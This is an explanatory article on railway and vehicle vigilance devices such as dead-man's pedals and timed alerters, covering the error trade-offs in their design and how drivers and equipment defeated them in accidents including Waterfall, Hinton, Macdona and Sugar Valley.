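# Vigilance devices and how operators defeat them: verifying that a human is in control

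## What an engagement check is meant to prove

A vigilance device tests whether the person operating or supervising a machine is still attending to it, and warns the person or stops the machine if the person fails the test. Railways have used these devices for more than a century, and ships' bridges and many newer cars have them too. They include pedals that a train driver must hold down, timers that a driver or a ship's officer must keep resetting, sensors in steering wheels, and cameras pointed at a driver's face. A procedure, such as a radio call to a night watchman every half hour, can do the same job. Here, "engagement check" means any device or procedure meant to show that a human operator is attending to the task.

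The simplest engagement check is a spring-loaded pedal that a train driver must hold down with one foot to keep the brakes off. If the foot comes up, the power cuts out and the brakes go on. Engineers call a handle, pedal or switch of this kind a dead-man's control. If the pedal has been down for the last forty minutes, what does that prove?

When a pedal has been held down for forty minutes, an engagement check strictly proves only that something has pressed on it for that long. That something is probably the foot of a driver in the driver's seat, who is usually awake and, if awake, usually watching the line. Each of these assumptions is reasonable but could be wrong, and the railway relies on all of them at once. Jankovich (1972), in *Human Factors Survey of Locomotive Cabs*, a study for the US Federal Railroad Administration, wrote that railways take good performance of an "irrelevant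 task" (holding the pedal) as evidence of good performance of the relevant one (driving the train).

### The ladder of claims

It helps to separate the things that a check might show, from the weakest claim to the strongest.

Presence means only that a person is at the controls, while response means that the person reacts to a prompt, or works a control, within a set time. A driver who has fallen asleep upright with a heavy foot on the pedal is present but will not respond. Railway engineers have long treated these as two separate checks. *Simple Vigilance and Deadman Device*, a paper on an electronic unit for locomotives, lists as essential both an effective dead-man function and a constant check that the driver is alert, although a driver can answer a buzzer without being fully alert.

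The next level is attention, which means the person is taking in the information the task requires. A driver reading messages on her phone can silence a buzzer on time all afternoon with her free hand and still not know what the last signal showed.

The next level above attention is the capacity to intervene, which means having the time, knowledge, authority and working controls needed to change the outcome. A supervisor in a self-driving lorry may watch the road without a lapse but spot a loose tyre only half a second before the lorry hits it, too late to react. Ten seconds' warning would not help him either if a mechanic had disconnected the brake.

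The top rung is meaningful human control, which means that a human determines what the machine does and is answerable for it. A dispatcher who receives a routing plan from a computer each morning may lack this control even if he reads the plan, understands it, and has an hour and full authority to change it. If he signs it every day because he assumes it is better than anything he would come up with, the computer is still determining the routes.

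A higher level of engagement doesn't always include the lower ones. A driver staring hard at a figure beside the track is paying attention but may not notice the buzzer, and so may not respond to it. A failed check at a low level is therefore also imperfect evidence about the higher levels.

Jankovich describes an experiment that tested whether a simple check of engagement can indicate vigilance. The subjects did a task resembling the monitoring of railway signals while either holding a dead-man's handle or responding to one of three arrangements of sounds. The experimenters looked at whether performance on the side task slipped before performance on the main task, since a useful warning has to come first. Tension in the muscles that maintain posture did not indicate perceptual vigilance, and performance on a listening task did not indicate performance on a visual one. But the study also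 concluded that some of the devices could slow the decline in the main task. A buzzer may therefore help keep a driver awake even if his response to it is weak evidence that he is awake, and it is easy to confuse the two.

### The five parts of a check

Every engagement check has a state of interest (what the designer wants to know), a proxy (a measurable signal of that state), a sensor, a decision rule that turns the sensor's reading into pass or fail, and a consequence. One common device, the alerter, is a timer that requires a response from the train driver and applies the brakes if none comes.

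| Part | Dead-man's pedal | Alerter | In-car camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of interest | Driver is conscious and at the controls | Driver is awake | Driver is watching the road |
| Proxy | Pressure on the pedal | A reply to a light or buzzer | Direction of gaze, position of eyelids |
| Sensor | Switch or valve under the pedal | Button, or contacts on the controls | Infrared camera and software |
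| Decision rule | Force stays above a minimum | Reply comes within a set time | Eyes leave the road for no longer than a set time |
| Consequence | Power off, brakes on | Brakes on | Warnings, then withdrawal of assistance |

Engineers put most of their effort into the bottom three rows, but most of the doubt concerns the link between the first row and the second. Even a switch that measures pedal pressure perfectly does not show whether the operator is in control.

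### False passes and false alarms

An engagement check can give a false pass, by indicating an engaged operator when there is none, or a false alarm, by indicating that an engaged operator is disengaged.

A pedal that must be held down can stop a train when the driver is alert and fail to stop it when he is unconscious. Jankovich cites a case study of an elderly train driver who had to keep a pedal down for 55 minutes between stops, with no means of changing feet. Pressing steadily on a spring causes cramp. A driver can ease it by rolling his foot from side to side, but then he worries that the foot will slip off and set the emergency brakes. If it does, the train stops even though he is awake. A lighter spring would spare him the cramp, but an unconscious driver's leg could also hold it down more easily.

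This is a general problem in signal detection. The International Labour Organization's Encyclopaedia (2011) explains the theory using an observer who is looking for, say, a faulty product. Each item presents some amount of evidence that it is faulty. Faulty items present more on average, but the amount varies from one occasion to the next. If the ranges for faulty and sound items overlap, no cut-off can sort every item correctly.

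The same goes for operators. Suppose that a check gives each operator a score. Engaged operators average 60 and disengaged ones 40, and both groups spread around their averages in a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 10. The check sounds an alarm at any score below a threshold c. Write Φ(z) for the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations from its mean. Then:

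- false alarm rate = Φ((c − 60)/10)
- false pass rate = 1 − Φ((c − 40)/10)

With the threshold at 50, the false-pass and false-alarm rates are both about 16%. Raising it to 60 cuts false passes to about 2%, but half of all engaged operators then set off the alarm. Lowering it to 40 cuts false alarms to about 2%, but half of all disengaged operators then pass. Moving the threshold reduces one error only by increasing the other. To reduce both, the designer needs a proxy that better separates engaged from disengaged operators. For example, if engaged operators averaged 80 instead of 60, a threshold of 60 would hold both errors to about 2%.

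The numbers are invented, but they illustrate a second difficulty, that most alarms are false when disengagement is rare. If the threshold is 50 and the operator is disengaged in 100 of 10,000 checks, the device catches about 84 of the 100 and misses 16. It also sounds roughly 1,570 alarms at engaged operators, so about nineteen in twenty alarms are false even though the device is right 84% of the time. A designer who wants operators to tolerate the device therefore has a strong reason to loosen the threshold, which also lets more sleeping drivers pass the check.

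### Four ways to miss a disengaged operator

False passes come about in four main ways, and they call for different remedies.

The operator's body may satisfy the check involuntarily, through dead weight or reflex. In the case study above, the engineer sat on a bicycle-type seat that would have tended to throw him forward if he fainted, with his full weight on the safety pedal. In the 2003 derailment at Waterfall, near Sydney, the weight of an incapacitated driver did keep the pedal down. Fruhstorfer, Langanke and colleagues (1977), in *Neurophysiological Vigilance Indicators and Operational Analysis of a Train Vigilance Monitoring Device*, suspected that years of practice might let a driver work an alerter correctly while barely awake. They studied drivers on an electric engine, compared trained and untrained subjects in a laboratory simulation while recording brain activity and eye movements,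 and added a monotonous car-driving test. Their interim finding was that engine drivers spontaneously fall into a rhythm of operating the device, which continues at low levels of vigilance.

A machine may satisfy the check instead of a person. Many alerters treat any movement of the controls as evidence of an active driver, which is sensible as long as only the driver can move them. If an automatic function produces the same electrical signal, the timer resets with no human involved. An automatic horn reset the timer this way before the freight-train collision at Hoxie, Arkansas, in 2014.

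A person can trick the check by faking the proxy it measures or having a colleague supply it. Jankovich thought that the pedals of his day "could be easily circumvented", and this was one of his reasons for abandoning muscular effort as a proxy.

Finally, someone may have switched the check off, or it may have broken and not been repaired. This may be the most dangerous case for a crew that still relies on the check. In 1974 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, recommended requiring dead-man's controls, overspeed devices and other safety devices on locomotives. It added that every crew member should know when such a device was not working. Jankovich found no industry-wide standard for the pedal in 1972, and some companies had no pedal at all.

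The word "defeat" is best kept for deliberate acts that satisfy, silence or disconnect a check without the engagement it is meant to prove. Tricking a device or switching it off to be rid of it is a defeat, but a driver fainting or a relay breaking is not. The distinction matters for design because a driver who is annoyed by a pedal may well work out how to get around a better one, whereas an unconscious driver cannot.

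### Where the need came from

Dead-man's controls appeared on electric trains at the start of the twentieth century, and they spread as companies took the second person out of the cab. *The New York Subway*, the Interborough Company's own book on its new line, describes a controller that cut the power and applied the brakes if the motorman took his hand off it while the train was moving. The company called this a recent invention and claimed the first practical use of it. *The New York Subway Instruction Car (1904)*, in Scientific American, described the same handle and a second safeguard, an automatic trip that braked the train if the motorman missed or ignored a stop signal. The trip did this without needing any evidence that he was at the controls.

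Street tramway companies turned to one-person crews to save money. Hawthorn Tram Depot's *Birney Safety Cars in Melbourne* dates the first Birneys, which were light one-man tramcars, to 1916, when the Seattle Electric Company took delivery. The Henry Ford's *American Car Company Streetcar, 1922*, a museum note on a surviving example, explains that tramway companies were economizing because of competition from cars. The Birney ran with one operator instead of the usual two, and a "dead man" controller stopped it if the operator unexpectedly let go.

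Main-line railways then also tried to replace a crew member with a device. Time magazine reported that the Chicago, Burlington & Quincy Railroad hired a single engineer for each of its new diesel locomotives and installed a dead-man's control to substitute for the fireman, who on a steam engine fed the fire and helped keep a lookout. The firemen's union fought back and won agreements with individual railroads in 1935 and 1936, then a national agreement in 1937 that kept a fireman on nearly all diesels.

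By 1949 the union wanted a second fireman, and a federal emergency board heard the case. The National Mediation Board's *PEB 070 Report* (2025) gives the emergency board's finding that the automatic stop was of value in rare emergencies, but that there were "reasonable doubts" about its total efficacy. The union wanted a competent second person in the cab to keep a lookout and to take over if the engineer collapsed. A dead-man's control covers only the collapse, and it can only stop the train. This does not establish that a lone engineer was dangerous. The emergency board noted that early diesels with one engineer in the cab, and maintenance men in the engine room behind, had covered considerable mileage with a satisfactory safety record.

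Besides the colleague, operators lost much of their work to automation, and that work had itself been an engagement check. A carter who stops steering soon ends up in a ditch, where the lapse is obvious. When a machine holds the course or speed, the operator's lapse goes unnoticed until the operator is needed. Jankovich describes a train driver at running speed as having little to do but watch for rare exceptions, and the studies he reviewed attributed drivers' fatigue to underload, monotony and boredom combined with stress. One review placed the decline in attentiveness one to three hours into uninterrupted driving. Laboratory psychologists call such a decline the vigilance decrement, which *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, by Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, defines as a gradual loss of the ability to monitor the environment and detect rare but critical events. Partly automated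 cars now present the same problem. *Countering the Vigilance Decrement*, a simulator study by Jing Chen of Rice University and colleagues, starts from the observation that these cars need a human to monitor the road, and that humans are notoriously bad at monitoring for long periods. Because the operator must stay ready with almost nothing to do, designers add a small task to show readiness. Jankovich considered this task a useful addition to the driver's load, though not enough to overcome the effect of a monotonous cab.

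## Presence: dead-man's handles and pedals

The oldest of these small tasks is holding down a handle or pedal. The driver has to do so little that the task can't prove much about him.

### From the pedal to the brakes

On a diesel locomotive of the 1940s, compressed air linked the driver's foot to the brakes. A pipe full of air runs the length of the train. The brakes stay off while the pressure in the pipe is high, and go on when it drops. Patterson (1949), in *Report No. 3290*, an accident report for the Interstate Commerce Commission, which then regulated US railways, described how the pedal fitted into this arrangement on a Santa Fe freight locomotive:

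1. The pedal, a plate about six inches wide and less than three inches deep, works a valve in an air line. While the driver holds the pedal down, the valve keeps the brakes from applying.
2. When the pedal comes up, the pressure above a piston in the main brake valve falls, and the higher pressure on the other side moves the piston.
3. The piston pulls a slide valve along with it. This lines up a set of openings, air leaves the brake pipe, and the brakes go on.
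4. Air pressure also trips a switch on the cab wall, which drops the engines to idle and shuts off their fuel pumps.

Another valve lets the driver take his foot off the pedal in a parked locomotive once he has applied the locomotive's own brake firmly enough. There was also a cock for disabling the whole feature. On electric trains, the handle or pedal may hold an electrical circuit closed instead, and the brakes go on when the circuit opens. Both designs apply the brakes when air pressure or current is lost, so a burst pipe or a broken wire should also stop the train.

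Patterson was describing these parts because they had just injured a conductor. At about 3:20 in the morning on September 18, 1949, an engineer was taking a train of 104 freight cars out of the yard at Marceline, Missouri, at about 4 miles per hour in dense fog. He half rose from his seat and leaned out of the window to see the signals better, and his foot slipped off the pedal. The engines dropped to idle, the brakes gripped hard at the front, and the cars behind ran up against the ones ahead. The jolt threw the conductor against a partition in the caboose, the crew's van at the back. His glasses broke and he lost an eye.

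The pedal had worked as its designers intended. The engineer was awake, but his foot came off the pedal because he was trying harder than usual to see where he was going. The train was moving so slowly that it stopped before he could put his foot back and release the brakes.

The railway already knew that feet slipped off the pedal and had welded ridges along its edges to keep them on. Patterson's investigators had a person of average height lean out of the window and found that the ball of the left foot rose between half an inch and an inch and three-quarters, so the ridges didn't help. Patterson recommended that the railway find a better way to keep the foot from slipping. That is a reasonable response to Marceline, but many ways of keeping an alert engineer's foot on the pedal will also keep an unconscious engineer's foot there.

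### Holding the middle

A simple pedal can't distinguish deliberate pressure from the weight of a slumped operator. One solution is to require moderate force, so that the machine stops if the operator presses too lightly or too hard.

The clearest example is the three-position enabling switch on the handheld controller that a technician carries when she programs an industrial robot from inside its safety fence. The robot can move only while she squeezes the switch halfway, and it stops if she lets go or squeezes all the way. The third position is there because a frightened person may either let go or clench her hand, and nobody can predict which. The switch also stays off while a clenched hand relaxes, so the robot doesn't restart as her grip passes back through the middle position.

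This works well when a technician's hand reacts to danger, but it doesn't detect a technician who keeps a light, steady grip while looking away.

Sydney's State Rail Authority took a similar approach with the Tangara, a double-deck electric train that entered service in 1988. The driver had to keep the pedal in a central position, and too much or too little pressure would cut the power and apply the emergency brakes. Alternatively, he could twist the T-shaped power handle and hold it there. This let an alert driver rest his foot by using his hand, but it also meant that the train could keep running if an unconscious driver's body held either control in position.

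A pedal that must be held in a middle position can catch a slumped driver only if the weight of his legs falls outside the permitted range. After the accident at Waterfall in 2003, investigators measured the pedal forces on six Tangara trains for the NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall Railway Safety Investigation*. Setting the pedal took between 83.8 and 95.6 newtons, about the weight of 9 kg. Once it was set, the driver could ease off to between 39.4 and 54.4 newtons, the weight of 4 to 5.5 kg, before it released. State Rail had not specified a minimum release force, and its maintenance manuals had no standard for testing either the setting force or the release force.

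### Waterfall

On the morning of January 31, 2003, a four-car Tangara train with 47 passengers and two crew left Waterfall station, south of Sydney, for Port Kembla. It pulled away normally, but about 20 seconds later it went to full power and stayed there. It entered a left-hand curve with a 60 km/h limit at about 117 km/h, rolled over and hit a rock cutting. The driver and six passengers died.

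The NSW Ministry of Transport's investigators concluded that the driver had very probably collapsed soon after leaving the station. The forensic pathologist found the driver's arteries so badly blocked that, without the crash injuries, he would have given the blockage as the cause of death. No recording shows what the driver's feet were doing. The train had two data recorders, but State Rail had never finished commissioning them, so the investigators had to work out the train's speed from signal logs and simulations.

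The evidence against the pedal is therefore circumstantial but strong. The investigators found no sign that the brakes had come on before the train rolled over, and no mechanical or electrical fault to explain it. The dead-man equipment passed its tests after the crash, and the driver weighed about 118 kg.

To find out whether that mattered, the investigators had three police officers of the driver's height and build pretend to be unconscious in a train simulator. For anyone over 110 kg with both feet well forward, the weight of the legs alone held the pedal in its set position. A man of the driver's build could hold it there with one foot and his legs crossed. Volunteers then repeated some of these scenarios in the non-driving cab of a moving Tangara, which confirmed the results. The twist handle also stayed set sometimes, but not reliably, so the pedal was more likely to be at fault.

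Another possible explanation was that the driver had fallen asleep. He was on his second early shift after five weeks' holiday, and the investigators thought brief involuntary sleep was a serious possibility if one set the medical evidence aside. Whether he was asleep or dying, the weight of his legs could have held the pedal in position. The distinction matters more for what anyone could have expected of the system. State Rail's documents showed that its designers never meant it to catch lapses of attention, so even a perfect pedal would not have detected a driver who was merely drowsy and had his foot in the right place.

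State Rail had known about the problem for 14 years. In November 1988, an instructor in its training unit wrote to the manager of the Tangara project that if he rested his feet well forward on the pedal, his legs were heavy enough to keep it set while the train was under power. In December 1990, the manufacturer, A. Goninan & Co., replied that it could not reproduce this. In March 1991, it wrote that this was theoretically possible, but only if the driver weighed more than 115 kg.

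Goninan's estimate was close to what the simulator tests later found. But a train driver can weigh 115 kg, and the driver at Waterfall was about 3 kg heavier than that. During the 12 years before the accident, staff and consultants wrote many letters, studies and risk assessments about the system's weaknesses. The only change the investigators found in how it worked was that State Rail had reversed the direction in which the handle twisted, for occupational health reasons.

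The World Socialist Web Site (2003), which covered the public inquiry, reported that a witness named Anderson had identified the danger on a similar train in 1992 and raised it for the Tangara in 1994 and 1999. He testified that a rail steering committee dismissed his proposal for a further device on the grounds that the train's motion would shake an unconscious driver's foot off the pedal. The site is openly partisan, and this is one witness's account of a dispute he was part of. But State Rail could have checked the committee's claim in an afternoon with a heavy volunteer, and the tests on the moving train contradicted it.

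Routine testing couldn't have exposed the fault. Drivers checked the pedal every day, and every 90 days a maintenance engineer pressed it down until a light came on. Both tests confirmed that the pedal could detect a foot, but neither checked whether it could detect that a driver had collapsed, which was its purpose.

The investigators found that State Rail's medical procedures, among others, were based on the assumption that the dead-man system would always stop the train if a driver collapsed. The driver at Waterfall was obese and had a history of high blood fats, and a thorough examination should have led doctors to look further. Obesity raises the risk of heart disease, and on a Tangara it also raised the chance that the pedal would stay down, so the device was less reliable for the drivers who were more likely to need it.

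Goninan's lawyers argued that nobody can design a foot pedal without limitations, and that State Rail's specification had not required one. The first claim seems right. A designer could lower the upper limit on force so that the weight of an incapacitated driver's heavy legs would trip the brakes, but then heavy drivers who were awake would keep tripping them too. After the accident, the railway added a timed vigilance system. Progress reports on the inquiry's recommendations appeared every quarter from 2005 to 2020, the later ones from ONRSR, Australia's national rail safety regulator.

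### When something else holds the pedal

While investigating the driver's legs, the Waterfall investigators also learned that some drivers knew of colleagues who wedged one of the cab's red signal flags against the pedal to hold it in place. The investigators looked under the desk in the rear cab of the crashed train and found wear marks that fitted a flagstick. They examined a random sample of 29 other Tangara cars and found similar marks in every one. In eight of them, someone had also stuck a gum-like substance in the footwell, apparently for grip.

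Wear marks can't show how many drivers did this or how often, since one driver can mark many cabs over the years. Maintenance staff may also have used the flags while working on trains, but the investigators thought the extent of the marks and the gum pointed to drivers. They found no evidence that the driver who died had ever done it.

On February 8, 1986, a Canadian National freight train ran past a stop signal east of Hinton, Alberta, and hit an oncoming passenger train on a single track, killing 23 people. Foisy (1986), the judge who led the inquiry, concluded in *Report of the Commission of Inquiry into the Hinton Train Collision* that engineers routinely disabled the dead-man's pedal and that a weight placed on it was enough to do so. Employees, unions, managers and the federal regulator had long known this, and none of them had stopped it.

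It is much less clear whether the engineer, Jack Hudson, had disabled the pedal that morning. Maintenance staff had tested it before the train left Edmonton, and it worked. Nobody applied the brakes before the collision, although each train was visible from the other for about 19 seconds. Something kept the pedal down, possibly a weight or Hudson's own foot. He had slept at most three and a half hours before the shift, and he had uncontrolled diabetes and a history of high blood pressure. Foisy had no direct evidence of a heart attack or stroke but could not rule one out.

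The freight train's second locomotive had a better device, a "reset safety control", which requires the engineer to touch one of the main controls or press a button at regular intervals. The lead locomotive had only the pedal. Under an agreement with the engineers' union, Canadian National put locomotives with more comfortable cabs in the lead, but it had no policy of fitting those cabs with the newer device first. Foisy thought the collision would in all likelihood not have happened if the lead locomotive had had the newer device. That is plausible if Hudson was unconscious or fast asleep. If he was only half asleep, it depends on whether he would have kept resetting the device out of habit, as Fruhstorfer and colleagues suspected some drivers could.

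An object can hold a dead-man's control in place even when nobody is in the cab, so the control doesn't prove that an operator is present. On December 10, 2015, a Red Line train on Boston's subway left Braintree station with about 50 passengers and no operator. The operator had stepped off to work a bypass switch after a signal problem, and officials found a cord wrapped around the controller. The train passed through four stations before staff cut the power to the track.

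On February 28, 1975, a London Underground train ran through Moorgate station without slowing and hit the end of a dead-end tunnel, killing 43 people, including the driver. Witnesses on the platform had seen him sitting upright and facing forward. The official inspector, Lieutenant Colonel Ian McNaughton, found no fault in the train and no sign that the brakes had been applied. Releasing the dead-man's handle would have applied them, so the driver was presumably holding it until the impact. McNaughton could not establish whether he had acted deliberately or had suffered a sudden condition that the post-mortem did not reveal. A driver intent on killing himself would hold the handle down, and one whose mind had gone blank might do the same, so a working handle cannot distinguish either from a driver in control.

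### The second person on the train

The firemen's union argued in the 1940s that a pedal was no substitute for another person in the cab. In the accidents at Waterfall and Hinton, other crew members could have stopped the train but didn't, so these cases give some idea of how much protection another person provides.

State Rail counted the guard as one of its protections against a driver's collapse. The guard at Waterfall rode in the rear cab and had an intercom, a bell to signal the driver and an emergency brake, but used none of them. The train needed to slow by only about 10 km/h to round the curve without overturning, so even a fairly late brake application might have prevented the accident.

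But he had about 70 seconds after the train went to full power. In that time he would have had to notice the speed, decide it was wrong, probably call the driver and wait for an answer, and then apply the brake. He told the inquiry he realized the train was out of control only when it failed to brake at the usual place, and by then it was too late.

The train's speed was a poor warning to the guard. The train had been running fast for the previous 15 minutes, on stretches where that was allowed, and trains often exceeded the limits on the approach to the curve. Of 209 trains that passed in the week up to the accident, 77 had average speeds higher than a driver could reach while obeying the limits. A guard who stopped every train that felt too fast there would have stopped more than a third of them. This guard also knew the driver to be cautious.

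His training hadn't prepared him to overrule a driver. Guards were generally responsible for the train's safety, but State Rail gave them no defined duty to monitor the driver's alertness or speed, and they never practised taking over. Some were reluctant to challenge drivers. A driver and guard worked at opposite ends of the train and could finish a trip without knowing who the other was. The investigators also thought this guard was probably very tired.

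The Hinton crew had fewer of these excuses. Mark Edwards, the front-end trainman, was in the cab with Hudson, where he could see the signals and could have applied the brakes himself. The first critical signal required the train to slow to 30 miles per hour, and the next required it to stop. Edwards died in the collision and left no account of why he did nothing, but he had slept for at most five hours and had reportedly said he needed a good night's sleep.

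This suggests that a second person who has had the same poor rest and working conditions as the driver adds much less protection than one who has just come on duty. Suppose that a driver becomes incapable on one trip in 10,000, and that his colleague misses one such lapse in ten. If the two failures are independent, both happen on one trip in 100,000. If the tiredness that disables the driver also makes his colleague miss half of the lapses, both happen on one trip in 20,000, five times as often. Hudson and Edwards had both slept too little during the same lay-over at Edson. They took over the train there at about 6:40 in the morning, two hours before the collision, and spent most of that time in a hot, noisy cab on a long, slow climb.

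The conductor, Wayne Smith, was in the caboose, more than a mile behind the engine. He could not see what the signals showed, so the railway required him to radio the engine as the train approached certain signals and ask what they displayed. If he couldn't get through, he had to apply the emergency brake by pulling a cord in the caboose. This procedure was itself an engagement check, with a spoken reply as the proxy for engagement.

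Smith testified that he called repeatedly on two radios, got no answer, and never pulled the cord. He said he had not been worried, because the train seemed to be going at its normal speed and he thought he felt the brakes apply slightly.

Foisy doubted much of this. Two crew members at the back of the passenger train had their radios on and heard no calls, although later tests showed that calls from the caboose should have reached them. Smith said he had decided that one of his radios was broken, yet he took it with him when he jumped from the train and used it afterwards without apparent surprise. On the day of the collision, he told the police that the men in the engine must have been asleep, which conflicts with his later evidence that he thought the train was under control. More than three minutes also passed between the first unanswered call he described and the collision.

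Either Smith made the calls and did not act on a clear sign of trouble, or he skipped the check altogether. The procedure fails in both cases because braking depended on a tired man deciding to stop a heavy freight train over what might be a faulty radio. A dead-man's pedal at least applies the brakes without anyone having to judge whether the situation is serious enough.

The caboose also had a whistle that sounded whenever the brakes went on, to warn the crew of the jolt. Some crews found it annoying and tied a rag around it. Smith didn't remember hearing the whistle that morning, and he hadn't checked whether an earlier crew had muffled it. Nobody had braked, so it would have been silent either way. Smith could have inferred from the silence that the train was approaching a stop signal with its brakes off, but only if he knew the whistle was working. Foisy did not establish whether it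 was muffled. Smith could have checked the brakes by looking at the air-pressure gauges, but he said he never did.

The second crew members helped more after the crashes than before them. The Waterfall guard reached a signaller through a series of interrupted mobile phone calls. Smith radioed the dispatcher that there had been an explosion, then helped the next train's crew pull the undamaged cars, including 20 tank cars of dangerous goods, back from the wreck.

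## Response: timed alerters on trains and ships

The newer device on the second locomotive at Hinton and the one Sydney's railway added after Waterfall both require the driver to keep restarting a timer, instead of applying steady pressure. A flagstick or a heavy leg can hold a pedal down, but neither can release it and press it again.

### Hold, release, press again

The simplest version is the Sifa, which railways in Germany and some neighbouring countries use. The name is short for *Sicherheitsfahrschaltung*, or "safety driving circuit". The usual cycle works like this:

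1. The driver holds down a pedal or button for up to 30 seconds.
2. He lets it up briefly and presses it again, which restarts the timer.
3. If he keeps it down too long, a light comes on and then a buzzer sounds.
4. If he still does nothing for a few seconds, the train brakes to a stop.

Another version counts the distance the train has covered as well as the time.

A Sifa would probably have prevented the accident at Waterfall. After its 30-second timer ran out and a few seconds of warning passed, it would have applied the brakes well before the curve, unless the driver's foot had happened to move in time to reset the timer.

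The Sifa is less effective against habit, such as the rhythm that Fruhstorfer and colleagues observed in engine drivers. After several serious accidents in which drivers fell asleep but kept working the pedal, East Germany's state railway introduced the Sifa 86, a version in which a light comes on at random times and distances and the driver has to press a button in reply. He has to notice the light, so he can't respond just by keeping time. But after answering the same light thousands of times, he may be able to do it without being fully awake.

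### The US alerter and its formula

The US alerter uses a timer instead of a pedal that the driver must hold down. The driver can restart the timer with a button, and moving the throttle, horn handle, bell switch or certain brake controls also restarts it automatically. The federal rule, section 229.140 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations (FindLaw copy, current to January 2025), covers the lead locomotive of any train that runs faster than 25 mph, except passenger equipment, which has its own rules. At least three of the six automatic resets the rule lists must work at any time.

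If the engineer touches nothing, an alarm sounds when the timer runs out. On locomotives that entered service after early June 2013, a light comes on at least five seconds before the alarm. If the engineer still does not respond, the alerter applies the brakes, which railroads call a penalty application. Before a locomotive leads a train out of its first terminal, the crew must let the timer run out and check that the brakes go on. Like the daily pedal test on the Tangara, this test shows that the equipment works, but not that it distinguishes a drowsy engineer from an alert one.

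The automatic resets spare a busy engineer needless alarms, but moving a control restarts the timer even if the movement made no sense.

The timer runs for a shorter time when the train is going faster. If v is the speed in miles per hour, the interval T in seconds is

T = 2400 / v

Because the interval in seconds is 2400 divided by the speed in mph, the train nominally covers the same distance between prompts at any speed from 20 mph up, two-thirds of a mile (about 1,070 m). The rule allows ten seconds either way, so at 60 mph the distance can range from half a mile to five-sixths of a mile. Below 20 mph, a flat interval of 110 to 130 seconds replaces the formula, and the distance shrinks with the speed.

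To see how far a train can run after its engineer collapses, suppose the alarm sounds for 15 seconds before the brakes take hold and the train then slows at 0.15 metres per second per second.

| Speed | Timer interval | Prompts an hour if the engineer touches nothing else | Distance from last response to standstill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | 120 s | 30 | 1.5 km |
| 40 mph | 60 s | 60 | 2.4 km |
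| 60 mph | 40 s | 90 | 3.9 km |

At 60 mph, the train covers 1.07 km while the timer runs, 0.4 km while the alarm sounds and 2.4 km while braking. The alerter will stop the train, but perhaps not before the next red signal.

A timed alerter can also miss a short lapse. If an engineer at 60 mph nods off for ten seconds at a random moment in the 40-second cycle, the alarm has only about a one in four chance of sounding while he is asleep. A shorter interval would catch more of these naps but add more prompts. At 90 prompts an hour, an engineer with no controls to adjust already presses the button 720 times in an eight-hour shift, and this repetition trains him to press it without thinking.

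### Sugar Valley, 1990

At about 3:13 a.m. on August 9, 1990, Norfolk Southern train 188 ran past a stop signal at the end of a siding near Sugar Valley, Georgia, and hit another freight train nearly head-on. The collision killed train 188's conductor and the other train's engineer and conductor. Train 188's engineer survived and told investigators that he had called out "all stop" as he approached the signal and the conductor had called it back. The next thing he remembered was seeing the signal and the other train's headlight. He thought he must have nodded off in between.

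The engineer's locomotive had an alerter, which worked correctly in tests after the crash. The NTSB's *Collision and Derailment of Norfolk Southern Train 188* (1991) concluded that he could have cancelled its warnings in his sleep. The report drew on evidence from Donald Tepas, an expert on sleep loss, that sleepers can distinguish sounds and lights and respond to a familiar one by reflex. In a dark cab, the alerter's warning light was bright enough to be visible through closed eyelids. The engineer knew the light well and could have reset the timer by touching the console.

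The NTSB inferred that he had probably done this, since otherwise the alerter should have stopped the train, but the investigators' own figures don't support that inference. The engineer last moved the throttle about 2,500 feet before the point of collision, at about 26 mph, which left roughly 65 seconds. At that speed, the alerter showed a light after 60 seconds, and the light, the whistle and the release of air took another 27 to 30 seconds before the brakes went on. Even if the engineer had done nothing, the trains would have collided before the alerter applied the brakes. He applied the emergency brakes himself, nine and a half seconds before impact.

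His account suggests an even shorter lapse. In tests the next day, a crew in the same position could first see the signal from 1,385 feet, a distance his train would have covered in about 36 seconds. If he did see the signal and call it out, he can't have been asleep longer than that. So Sugar Valley is better evidence that a 60-second timer is too slow to catch a 30-second nap than that engineers reset alerters in their sleep. The NTSB wrote only that he "could have" reset his while asleep, but reflex resetting became a theme of its recommendations for the next decade.

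### Macdona, 2004

The evidence that an engineer can satisfy an alerter while barely conscious is much better at Macdona, Texas. Before dawn on June 28, 2004, a Union Pacific freight train ran into the side of a BNSF freight train that was moving off the main line into a siding. The NTSB's *Collision of Union Pacific Railroad Train MHOTU-23* (2006) reconstructs the last six minutes from the locomotive's event recorder:

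| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 4:57:25 | The train passes a flashing yellow signal (prepare to stop at the second signal) at 22 mph |
| 4:58:13 | The engineer opens the throttle to notch 4, and at 4:59:35 to notch 5 |
| 5:00:55 | The train passes a steady yellow signal (prepare to stop at the next signal) at 46 mph |
| By 5:02:48 | The engineer has sounded the horn three times |
| 5:02:52 | He eases the throttle to notch 3 |
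| 5:03:17 | The train has passed a red signal and hits the other train at about 44 mph |

The steady yellow required him to slow to 30 mph at once, and he told investigators that he would normally have slowed to about 10 mph there. The rules also required him to dim his headlight when he passed the front of the other train. He didn't, so he probably didn't know it was there. Yet he sounded the horn three times when he left the curve, as he always did. He remembered nothing of the trip.

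The engineer had spent about an hour and a half in bed during the previous 31 hours, though he had also napped on a sofa. The NTSB concluded that he had probably had one or more microsleeps, lasting seconds, early in the trip and then fallen into deeper sleep as he passed the steady yellow signal. It explained that working the throttle and horn is "highly practiced, nearly reflexive", and that a person falling asleep can keep doing it after he has stopped taking in signals. The conductor was most likely asleep too. He had not filled in the form on which he should have recorded the signals.

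The collision punctured a tank car of chlorine. The gas killed the conductor and two people in a nearby house.

Macdona differs from what the NTSB thought happened at Sugar Valley because the Macdona engineer never had to answer an alarm. His ordinary work kept restarting the timer. He last moved a control 25 seconds before the collision, and at 44 mph today's formula gives about 55 seconds before the alarm. A prompt that took thought to answer would have made no difference, because the alerter would not have issued it. To catch him, the designers would have had to remove the automatic resets and interrupt every engineer at regular intervals, even the busy ones.

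### Hoxie, 2014

At Hoxie, Arkansas, an automatic horn caused some of the alerter's resets. US trains sound two long blasts, a short one and another long one as they approach a public road crossing. Some locomotives have a horn sequencer, which sounds this pattern automatically. The engineer starts it with one push of a foot pedal, according to ISHN's *NTSB to railroad industry automated systems can't replace humans*. On one series of Union Pacific locomotives, every blast restarted the alerter's timer, even though the engineer had started only the first.

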